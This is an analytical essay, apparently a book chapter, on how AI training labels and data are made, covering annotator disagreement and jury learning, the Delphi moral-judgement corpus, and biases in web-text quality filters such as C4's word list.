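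Wulczyn and colleagues trained four kinds of simple classifier on vote shares and on the majority label, and compared the results. Training on shares brought the classifiers' scores closer to the annotators' votes, as it had with the photographs in CIFAR-10H. In the best classifier, the rank correlation between scores and votes rose from 0.59 to 0.68. All four also became slightly better at distinguishing comments that the majority had called attacks from those it hadn't. The shares evidently contained useful information about borderline cases.

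This approach needs several ratings per comment, and it doesn't protect a small group. If only one annotator in eight knows a dialect and the other seven call a harmless comment in it toxic, the share of toxic ratings is about 0.88, and a site that hides everything above 0.8 will hide the comment. The training data also no longer record that the dialect speakers were the ones who disagreed.

To keep that information, developers can model each annotator separately. The program learns from one person's ratings and predicts how that person would rate a comment they have never seen, as a film service predicts a viewer's opinion of a new film. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built such a model for toxicity in *Jury Learning*. Its average error in predicting individual people's ratings was 0.62 points on the rating scale, against 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. It also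 predicted the combined labels better, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41.

One drawback is that raters lose some privacy, because developers have to store each person's ratings and, if they want to compare groups, details such as race, gender and politics. Developers also end up attributing opinions to people who never expressed them.

### Letting the operator choose a jury

Gordon and colleagues use their model to make explicit whose judgements count. The operator of a website specifies the makeup of an imaginary jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The program then draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment and combines the predictions. It repeats the draw many times so that the verdict doesn't depend on which annotators happened to be picked. It can also show the smallest change to the jury that would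 reverse the verdict.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The proportion of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times that among the annotators of a large toxicity dataset, and the proportion of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The second figure is so high partly because the dataset had very few non-binary annotators. These juries changed the outcome for 14 per cent of comments.

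That result shows how much can depend on who labels the data, at least where moderators choose juries quite unlike the original crowd. It can't show that the new outcomes were better, since the experiment has no neutral standard to judge them by. An operator could just as easily fill the jury with people who find nothing offensive, and Gordon and colleagues say the method helps in the hands of "a well-intentioned actor". The method also only predicts how each juror would label a comment, so it leaves out the discussion in which real jurors might hear each other's reasons and change their minds.

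People also disagree about whether a chatbot's answers are safe. This disagreement is the subject of DICES, a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023. Munir and colleagues cite it among the evidence that no single standard of safety suits everyone, and that a good average score can hide much poorer performance for marginalised users.

### Some disagreement is just error

Not every minority answer is a valuable perspective. Wulczyn and colleagues discarded answers in which the same worker had marked a comment both as an attack and as not an attack, a contradiction that culture or experience does not explain. Their test questions excluded about 2 per cent of contributors.

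Other disagreements come from a difference in knowledge. In the example, all five annotators hold the same values, but only D and E understand the comment. Sending such comments to people who know the dialect, or letting the annotators discuss them, would be better than counting all five answers as equally legitimate. Munir and colleagues report that disagreement about hate speech can reach 71 per cent in conflict zones, and that only discussion among local experts, who can explain the context, resolves it.

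Clashes of values are harder to resolve. Anyone who wants to include all perspectives has to decide whether to include annotators who score high on racist beliefs and don't mind anti-Black language. Most people would want to give these annotators less weight, at least in deciding what Black users have to read. But that is a judgement about whose opinion should count, and it can't be derived from measures of how much annotators agree.

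A moderator must either leave a comment up or take it down, so even ratings kept separate need a rule for turning them into a decision. Jury learning also ends in a verdict. But keeping the ratings lets the operator see the disagreement and change the rule later. Once a dataset contains only majority labels, nobody can recover who disagreed, so it was useful that Jigsaw released the individual ratings for Civil Comments.

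### Annotators who check a machine's answer

Annotators now often confirm or correct labels that a program has suggested. Munir and colleagues describe this as a shift from writing labels to checking them. They say that annotators are significantly more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the harder work of disagreeing, an effect known as anchoring.

The review cites six studies for this but gives no figure for the size of the effect. It covers academic papers from seven conferences and leaves out most company reports, so it is limited as evidence about current practice. Frequent confirmation alone would prove little, since the suggestion may be right. A proper test would show wrong suggestions to one randomly chosen group of annotators, give another group the same comments without suggestions, and compare how often each group chooses the wrong label.

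Even fairly weak anchoring would matter, because the usual quality check, agreement between annotators, would not detect it. If two annotators each accept the program's suggestion on 95 of the same 100 comments, they must agree with each other on at least 90, whether the program is good or bad. Their agreement rate then mostly measures how often people accept suggestions.

Many toxicity researchers used Perspective's scores as labels instead of using annotators. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often picked a cut-off such as 0.7 without reporting it, trained models on the resulting labels and then used Perspective to evaluate those models. This evaluation would not penalise a model for mistakes it had learned from Perspective. AI companies also used Perspective to filter the text that language models learn from.

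These labels could also change without notice, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. One group rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known test set, with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which roughly halved the number of toxic prompts. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text and have also asked Jigsaw to release the annotation guidelines.

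### Tests, pay and the client's opinion

Annotators have practical reasons to give the answers the client expects. In the Wikipedia project, workers had to pass a ten-question test before they could start. About one in ten of the later questions was a hidden test, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 70 per cent lost access to the task. These tests are a good defence against careless work, but the client writes the answer key. If the key counted four harmless dialect comments as attacks, a worker who understood all ten comments would score 60 per cent and be rejected before labelling anything.

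Goyal and colleagues required candidates to answer 75 per cent of 50 screening questions correctly, and showed them an explanation for each wrong answer. They left out ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying, to avoid teaching candidates a correct answer. Their recruiting company then chose the highest-scoring candidates. That may still have removed some people with unusual views of what counts as toxic, in which case the measured differences between the pools are too small.

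Pay adds to the pressure, because clients can refuse to pay for work they consider wrong. Munir and colleagues report that workers in poorer countries respond by suppressing their own judgement and guessing "what the requester wants". Workers paid by the piece also earn most by giving quick, generic answers, since they are paid nothing extra for considering a comment's context. One study in the review estimates that unpaid tasks, such as searching for work, amount to a hidden tax of 33 per cent on workers' time.

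If ten workers each guess the client's view, their labels will be consistent and get a high reliability score. Munir and colleagues recommend paying workers for their time instead of by the piece, and letting them refuse a project without harming their ratings. They also cite research in which volunteers with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowd workers. Such volunteers are harder to find in large numbers, and a corpus the size of Civil Comments needs millions of ratings.

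## Delphi: a corpus of moral judgements

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put a program called Delphi online. Its labels cover right and wrong in general, rather than one quality of a comment as Perspective's do. Visitors could type in any action and get a judgement such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

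Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They made it by further training a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples that each pair an action or a statement with a judgement.

### Five datasets in one corpus

The researchers took the judgements from five existing datasets and left them as they stood.

| Dataset | Who wrote the situations | Where the judgement came from | Examples in the Norm Bank |
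|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Mostly Reddit users, advice-column readers and story writers | Paid workers, who wrote a rule about each situation | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Paid workers | The instructions, which asked for one moral and one immoral action | 144,000 |
| Scruples (dilemmas only) | Mostly Reddit users | Paid workers, who picked the less ethical of two actions | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media users | Paid workers, who marked posts as offensive or lewd | 28,242 |
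| ETHICS (short scenarios only) | Paid workers | Paid workers | 20,948 |

Social Chemistry supplies 87 per cent of the corpus. Its workers read a situation, such as a letter to the "Dear Abby" advice column, and wrote a rule of thumb about it, for example that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. The corpus uses "running the blender at 5am" as the example and "it's rude" as the label. Workers who disagreed could write different rules, so nobody had to settle disagreements at this stage.

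The corpus contains far fewer separate opinions than examples. Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules, from which the researchers made more examples by turning statements into questions and adding details of the situation. They also reversed rules, mostly automatically, so "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" produced "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the label "no, it is kind". In Moral Stories, each action appears in six forms, so the 144,000 examples come from about 12,000 stories with two actions each.

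Some of the labels aren't about morality. Any post that workers had marked as lewd became an example of something bad to say. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, note that Delphi labels drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice. Its answers are also that Mormons and pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee, although the reason is a religious rule for Mormons and health for pregnant women.

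### Forum votes and paid labels

*Scruples* (2020) also contains a much larger collection, which Delphi didn't use, of 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?". People there describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. The labels come from 626,714 judgements by other users. The median number of judgements per story is eight and the mean is 19, so a few stories must have attracted very large numbers.

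Scruples records the share of users who gave each answer, so it distinguishes stories that divided the forum from those that united it. The users also read more detailed accounts, averaging about 400 words, whereas Delphi's examples are often a single phrase. But they hear only the author's side, and they can read one another's comments before judging. They also enjoy judging strangers, which may make them stricter or more lenient than the public.

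ETHICS has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to Scruples. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to test how well language models predict widespread moral judgements. It covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. The commonsense part deliberately leaves out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This makes its labels more dependable, but a high score on them is weak evidence of how a model would judge contested cases. Scruples has many such cases, since people post on the Reddit forum because they aren't sure.

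### What 92.8 per cent measures

Jiang and colleagues' main result is that Delphi is right 92.8 per cent of the time, the average of 91.2 per cent for open questions and 94.3 per cent for statements it had to accept or reject. In both cases, three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of Delphi's written answers to 1,000 test examples was plausible, and the majority decided. "Plausible" is a fairly generous standard, since opposite answers to a hard question can both be plausible.

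The researchers also compared Delphi's answers directly with the labels in the corpus.

| Task | Delphi | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad or up to the individual | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Bad or not bad | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Accept or reject a statement | 98.0% | 50.0% |

Delphi made about one mistake in five when distinguishing good actions from neutral ones. Jiang and colleagues reasonably say that this boundary is often unclear, as with eating apples. The 98 per cent score for accepting or rejecting statements is less impressive than it looks, because many of the statements to reject were automatically reversed rules, such as "it is rude to protect someone's feelings", which few people would accept.

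For comparison, the language model GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent with no examples in its prompt and 82.8 per cent with 30. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) add scores of 79.4 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, both without examples. They conclude that general training doesn't enable a model to predict human moral judgement fully. That is true, but Delphi had learned from about 1.4 million examples in the same format, written by the same groups of workers. GPT-4 may have scored lower because it was unfamiliar with those workers' conventions or because it reflected other people's opinions, and neither would make its judgement worse.

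Delphi also reached 86.9 per cent accuracy after training on a thousandth of the data, roughly 1,400 examples, compared with 93.2 per cent on all of it. Most of its ability must therefore have come from the language model's earlier training. The corpus mainly trained it to express judgements in the expected form, and then improved its accuracy by about six points.

### Questions from the public

The website received more than four million queries. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council, visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Delphi also had no objection to spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, though it called $15 billion wasteful. Nautilus reported that Delphi called "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and later it made visitors tick three boxes accepting its terms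 before they could ask anything. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the researchers said Delphi had trouble with illegal acts. It could treat being in a hurry as an excuse for running a red light.

To measure prejudice, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them. It rejected none of the statements about gender or sexual orientation, but 6.1 per cent of those about rich, poor and homeless people and other economic groups. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi may therefore have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world, where homeless people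 often can't exercise rights they have on paper.

The researchers then trained a new version, Delphi+, on 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. At least three workers checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Delphi+ had half Delphi's error rates, at 0.7 and 0.1 per cent, and its accuracy on the Norm Bank was almost the same. Anchoring on Delphi's answers could have led the workers to miss some of its mistakes.

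The 2025 article also describes a hybrid that combines Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Given "mass genocide for greater good", it works as follows:

1. It rephrases the question and splits it into parts, and Delphi judges each one. "Mass genocide" comes out as negative and "achieve a greater good" as positive.
2. It applies Gert's rules to the whole question and to its parts.
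3. It marks pairs of judgements that contradict each other.
4. It discards judgements until the rest conflict as little as possible, and gives the verdict that remains, which here is negative.

The hybrid did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on provocative questions from the website and 2.0 per cent worse on the Norm Bank. Some loss is to be expected, because Norm Bank scores measure agreement with the workers, and the hybrid's rules sometimes lead it to a different answer from theirs.

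### Description or verdict?

Talat and colleagues object to the whole project, whatever its accuracy. A survey can describe what people think about an action, but calling an action wrong means saying that people shouldn't do it. In their view, a program that produces moral judgements is therefore prescriptive, even if its makers call it descriptive.

Talat and colleagues also think that averaging moral judgements makes no sense. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can come close to the truth because the ox has a weight, but nothing similar guarantees that the average moral opinion is right. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could adopt them. Societies have abandoned such views partly through argument, but nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible. The workers whose judgements it was trained on never saw the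 new questions it answers, and Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy".

Jiang and colleagues reply that they set out only to describe common moral judgements, not to endorse those in the corpus. They defend learning from many people's judgements as a way to limit the influence of researchers' own values. The idea comes from John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could look for shared principles in ordinary people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes override popular opinion, and the researchers accept this. They also argue that software already makes morally important decisions, for instance when it screens job applicants, and that if its designers leave morality out, it still picks up unchosen moral attitudes from its training text.

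The defence that Delphi only describes moral judgements is weak for the website, which gave visitors a bare "it's wrong". Reporting the share of workers who would condemn an action would describe their judgements, but printing only the more likely answer hides the dissenters and reads as a ruling. The defence is weaker still for some other uses, where Delphi's predictions act as rules. The researchers used it to choose the most moral sentences for computer-written stories, and others have used it to steer characters in text games away from harmful actions.

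But Talat and colleagues go too far in suggesting that any such model must prescribe. A model could instead predict that "about 60 per cent of American crowd workers would call this wrong", which a survey could test. They accept that a model might be useful for describing a population's views, provided researchers compare it with surveys and other established methods. Delphi would struggle to meet that standard. According to the 2025 article, its workers were mainly educated white Americans. The article describes Delphi as predicting the judgements of "US participants", a more modest claim than the earlier version's "people's ethical judgments". Delphi labelled eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there consider it unclean.

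The argument that leaving morality out is also a choice is a good one against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that a crowd's judgements are the right thing to put in. Talat and colleagues prefer specific safety measures, and point out that a seat belt protects people without understanding ethics. Such measures work well for cars, and probably for software that screens job applicants, where designers can test for particular kinds of discrimination. They work less well for a chatbot that people ask for personal advice, because almost any useful answer will favour some values over others.

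Researchers still make moral choices when a model learns from a crowd, because they decide which datasets to use. Jiang and colleagues, for example, included Social Bias Frames specifically to reduce racism and sexism.

Later researchers can also treat labels that describe people's moral judgements as the correct answers. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) says that commonsense morality, one of the concepts it tests, concerns "moral correctness" and not only what people believe. A model that disagreed with the labels would then count as mistaken, even if it only reflected another country's customs. *JETHICS* (2025) partly addresses this with a Japanese dataset in categories much like those of ETHICS, including about 20,000 examples of commonsense morality. Testing one model on both datasets could show whether it follows American or Japanese judgements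 more closely, though the datasets also contain different situations.

### Choosing between two cases

Other researchers show people two cases and ask them to choose between them, rather than asking whether an action is right or wrong. They then train a model to predict the choices. Delphi also had a mode of this kind, trained on the Scruples dilemmas, but the institute removed it from the website.

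The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Steed and Williams (2020), in *Heuristic-Based Weak Learning for Automated Decision-Making*, reanalysed about 1.5 million decisions by 51,211 visitors. They reduced each choice to counts of the kinds of people it saved, such as old people, pregnant people or people crossing legally. A standard model trained on these counts correctly predicted 69.8 per cent of new choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

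They did the same with a study of kidney allocation, in which 289 crowd workers chose between imaginary patients. The patients were young or old, drank rarely or often, and did or didn't have other health problems. That gives eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and every worker judged all 28. A model trained on the choices predicted 86.0 per cent of them. The figure is probably higher here partly because the patients varied in only three ways.

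Questions in this format are more definite than Delphi's, because somebody has to decide who gets a kidney and the model's answer applies only to that decision. But a choice between two patients doesn't record the reason for it. One worker may favour the younger patient because she would gain more years of life, and another because the older patient has already had a long life. They would make the same choice in every pair, but might disagree about a young patient who has only a few years to live even with a new kidney.

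The kidney researchers asked workers to explain their strategies, and most described simple rules, such as choosing the younger patient and then, if the ages matched, the one who drank less. Steed and Williams built a model from the three most common rules, weighted by their popularity. It predicted 85.6 per cent of the choices, almost as many as the model trained on the choices themselves. So a short written answer can predict choices nearly as well as 28 labels, though it may not explain why age or drinking should matter.

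A forced choice also hides refusals to choose. Suppose 60 of 100 people think a lottery should decide who gets the kidney, but the form only lets them pick a patient, so they pick at random. The other 40 all choose the younger patient. About 70 of the 100 answers will then favour the younger patient, and a model will learn this as the view of a clear majority, although most people wanted a lottery. An "either" or "neither" button would reveal this, but the designers would then need a rule for what to do when that option gets the most votes.

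The format also gives weak and strong feelings equal weight. Someone who slightly prefers the patient who drinks less counts as much as someone who thinks it outrageous to ration medicine by drinking habits. Asking people to rate how strongly they feel would help, but they may interpret the rating scale differently from one another or exaggerate to get their way.

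## Quality filters for language model training text

Most of Delphi's ability came from the pretraining of the language model it was built on. Pretraining text comes mostly from the web, and there is too much of it for anyone to read, so developers rely almost entirely on programs called filters to choose the pages. Filters remove spam, pornography and text that seems badly written, and sometimes also hazardous knowledge, such as instructions for making weapons.

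### Rules for discarding pages

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. One of the best-documented collections made from it is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from the snapshot of April 2019. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, list its main rules:

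- Delete any line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop.
- Delete any page with fewer than five sentences, or with the "lorem ipsum" text that designers use as filler.
- Delete any page that a language detector rates as less than 99 per cent likely to be English.
- Delete any page that contains a word from a list of obscene and offensive words.

The English part of the snapshot held 1.4 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), and C4 kept 156 billion of them, about 11 per cent. The rules take little computing power to apply and are fairly crude. For example, a poem or a list of ingredients usually fails the punctuation rule.

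Other filters reject a page by its address, before its text is analysed. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that combines a list of 4.6 million banned domains with a score for suspicious words in the address. It reports that commonly used lists also blocked popular blogging platforms and pop culture websites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) identifies adult pages with a list of about 3.7 million addresses, taken from a collection that schools usually use to control internet access. Blocking a whole blogging platform does little harm in a school but may remove a lot of ordinary writing from a language model's training data.

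### What has counted as good text

Developers use rules to remove junk text. To select the best of what remains, they also need a standard of good text, and they have used several.

| Training text | What certified a page |
|---|---|
| WebText, for GPT-2 (2019) | A Reddit post linking to it had at least three upvotes |
| Filtered Common Crawl, for GPT-3 (2020) | It resembled Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had voted for |
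| Filtered Common Crawl, for LLaMA (2023) | It passed a classifier that took Wikipedia as its standard |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | A language model's idea of educational value |
| DCLM (2024) | It resembled instruction data and popular forum explanations |

OpenAI never released WebText, so *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined an open copy of it. In that copy, 1 per cent of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75 per cent of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. In 2016, 71 per cent of Reddit's users were male and 59 per cent were between 18 and 29. A link needed three upvotes on Reddit to be included, which shows that a few of these users liked it, though some may have voted without opening it.

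For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell three trusted collections (Wikipedia, books and WebText) from random web pages. The company then selected pages at random, giving those with higher classifier scores a better chance of being kept. This filter and the removal of duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Because WebText had been selected using Reddit votes, those votes indirectly affected which pages were kept, including pages that no Reddit user had linked to.

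Instead of relying on people's votes, FineWeb-Edu's makers had the language model Llama 3 judge the educational quality of web pages, according to *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026). A smaller classifier applies the same standard at scale, scoring pages from 0 to 5. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2025) explains that DCLM's classifier learned to recognise text from OpenHermes, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and highly upvoted posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. DCLM's standard of quality was therefore based partly on chatbot-style writing and partly on Reddit votes, which were still in use five years after GPT-2.

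### What the classifier's score measures

Many people assume that these classifiers select the web pages most like the trusted texts. The mathematics gives a different answer. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of trusted texts and web texts, n of each. If texts of a certain kind have probability p_good in the trusted set and p_web on the web, the training data will contain about n × p_good trusted examples of that kind and n × p_web web examples. A classifier trained with log loss learns the trusted share of them, and n cancels:

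$$s = \frac{p_{\text{good}}}{p_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{web}}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by p_web gives s = r/(r + 1), where r = p_good/p_web. The score s increases with r, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by r.

If text X has a probability of 0.02 in the trusted set and 0.01 on the web, its score is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01), or 0.67. If text Y has a probability of 0.10 in the trusted set and 0.20 on the web, its score is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.20), or 0.33. Y is five times as common as X in the trusted set, but X scores higher because it is much rarer on the web. If developers keep only texts that score above 0.5, they discard texts like Y, even though these make up a tenth of the trusted set.

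### Better test scores without a closer match

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), from Apple and the University of Oxford, looked for this effect in practice in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They filtered a large web collection with five trusted sets in turn and trained small language models on the results, each with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as the researchers kept smaller shares of the web collection. With a trusted set of mathematical pages, however, a very strict filter lowered accuracy again, probably because the selected pages were too specialised.

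The researchers also measured each model's log loss when it predicted the next token in the trusted set. If a model reproduces the distribution of its training text perfectly, this loss is

$$\text{loss} = H(\text{trusted}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted} \,\|\, \text{filtered})$$

The first term, the entropy of the trusted set, doesn't depend on the filter. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the filtered text becomes less like the trusted text. So if a stricter filter brought the data closer to the trusted set, the loss should keep falling. With four of the five trusted sets, it fell at first and then rose. With two of those four, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. With the fifth set, made of ARC-Easy's own questions, test accuracy and loss improved together.

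To find out why, the researchers split KnowledgePile into ten bands by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models got better at predicting the top band and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The texts in the bottom band resemble ordinary web pages, as Y does, so the filter had in effect rejected part of the collection used as its standard. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top band raised its ARC-Easy score, but fine-tuning on the whole collection did not.

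Another experiment tested whether filtering is only a substitute for having enough trusted text. The researchers took the 20 per cent of the web scored as most similar to OpenOrca and used it as a new trusted set, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set scored 50.1 per cent. They then used the same set to filter the web again, and a model trained on the top 1 per cent scored 53.8 per cent.

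That doesn't mean the score measures quality in general. Texts in OpenOrca are shorter than typical web texts, and the classifier learned to give short texts high scores. The bias went away only when the researchers trained the classifier against shorter web texts. They also proposed a test of what "quality" ought to mean, which is that a model trained on clean text should do better than one trained on dirty text, even when both are tested on dirty text. Training on cleaner mixtures mostly had this effect when they made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they used the classifier's score to measure cleanliness.

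The models in this study were small and most tests were about school science, so the size of the gains may not carry over to larger models. But the ranking by ratio follows from how the classifier learns, and any trusted set will have some equivalent of Y.

### Whose school newspaper scored well

Gururangan and colleagues asked which writers a filter like GPT-3's would keep. OpenAI hadn't published the filter, so they rebuilt it from the description in the GPT-3 paper, using counts of words and short phrases. Their copy correctly distinguished trusted text from random web text 91.7 per cent of the time. They then scored 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suited the purpose because they are all the same kind of publication, and the researchers could look up the income, education and population of the area around each school.

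Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length of a piece raised it by 9.

The differences between schools were smaller. After controlling for the other factors, each of these changes went with a rise of about one point in a newspaper's average score:

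- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a university degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

The researchers estimate that these effects combined would give a newspaper from a school in an entirely urban county a score about 13 points higher than one from a school in an entirely rural county, if the urban school also had eight times as many students, home values four times as high and 40 percentage points more graduates nearby. Still, all the factors they measured explain only 14 per cent of the variation in scores between schools.

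The filter might favour students at well-funded schools because they write better, so the researchers compared its scores with three other judgements of writing. Scores for news articles from reliable and unreliable outlets did not differ significantly. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tend to describe personal experience. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than fan fiction.

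Those comparisons answer most of the objection. A filter that can't distinguish reliable from unreliable news, and whose scores barely vary with an examiner's mark, is mainly measuring subject and style. Gururangan and colleagues don't offer a neutral alternative and doubt that one exists, since examiners and prize juries have preferences too. They also didn't train a language model on the filtered text, so they couldn't test whether such a model works less well for people from rural areas.

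### The word list in C4

C4 didn't use a quality classifier, but its list of banned words also removed some groups' writing more than others'. The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Blocking too many words does almost no harm there, because users can still type them, but in C4 a single listed word is enough to remove a whole page.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without the list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8 per cent, but 21 per cent of the tokens. The deleted pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving pages about 430. This difference is to be expected, since a long medical or legal article has more chances to contain a listed word than a short advert.

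The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were mainly sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identities the researchers looked for, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted. They read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. Most of the pages they read were sexual or offensive, however, so the list often removed what its users wanted removed.

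The researchers then estimated the dialect of each page with a program trained on tweets from known locations and census data about the people living there.

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages deleted by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Some of this gap may come from the method. The list includes a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves in a friendly way, and the word probably also leads the program to classify a page as African American English. The same word would then cause a page to be both counted as dialect and removed. The 42 per cent figure is therefore uncertain for Black writers in general, but the list is still flawed, because it removes these pages for a word that is inoffensive in context.

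After filtering, only 0.07 per cent of the pages in C4 were in African American English and 97.8 per cent were in White-aligned English. The word list can't be the main cause of this imbalance, because without it the share of African American English would still have been only about 0.11 per cent. Most of the imbalance came from the pages that had passed the other rules, or from how the dialect program classified them.

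### The 2026 audit of four filters

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (June 2026) audited C4's word list and three other filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They ran the filters on sentences from more than 100,000 Common Crawl pages and compared the results for sentences that mention different groups, including transgender people and cisgender people (those who aren't transgender).

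| Filter | How it works | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | Mainly sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | A list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma | A classifier trained on Jigsaw's toxicity labels | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | A language model trained further on posts from banned Reddit forums | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The paper concludes that all the systems it tested flag mentions of marginalised groups too often, especially mentions of transgender people. Among the filters, its figures support this only for C4's word list. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often, apparently because its slurs target other groups, and the remaining two filters flagged the groups at similar rates.

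The percentages are also easy to misread, because the researchers calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. For example, a word list might treat two groups identically, flagging ten of 1,000 sentences about cisgender people and ten of 1,000 about transgender people. If other filters flagged ten more of the cisgender sentences and three more of the transgender ones, the word list would account for 10 of the 20 flagged sentences in the first group and 10 of the 13 in the second. Those rates, 50 and 77 per cent, are close to the ones in the table. The real word list may well flag transgender mentions more often, and Dodge and colleagues' results for sexual orientation make that plausible. To confirm it, researchers would need the rates among all sentences, flagged or not.

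In the audit, human annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that the filters flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, flagged a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. An annotator wanted to keep it because people with warts would otherwise lose useful health information.

Only two people annotated the sentences, both linguistics students on an internship. They agreed on 85 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.46, which is moderate at best. The researchers chose the 500 sentences to over-represent cases where the filters and other safety software disagreed. Clear cases, such as plain pornography, are therefore probably rarer in the sample than in the text that filters remove, so the 88.5 per cent figure probably overstates how much of that text the annotators would keep.

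The annotators' standard was also lenient. They recommended keeping 22 sentences for the sake of sex workers' visibility, including an advert for call girls in Hyderabad. Many developers would delete that advert, and a different pair of annotators might have recommended deleting it. The audit gives good reason to doubt the filters' decisions on individual sentences, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

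It also found that the filters missed harmful text. The researchers ran three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. One classed 2,948 of them as toxic or demeaning to a group. Guardrails also make mistakes, but the figure suggests that a fair amount of abuse gets through because it contains no listed word.

### The case for filtering

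Nobody in this debate proposes training on the raw web. Much of it is menus, adverts, privacy notices and duplicated text, and Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable. Developers who use quality classifiers can also cite better results on the same budget. According to Turki and colleagues, models trained on FineWeb-Edu performed as well as models trained on 350 billion tokens of unselected English web text, while using a tenth as many tokens.

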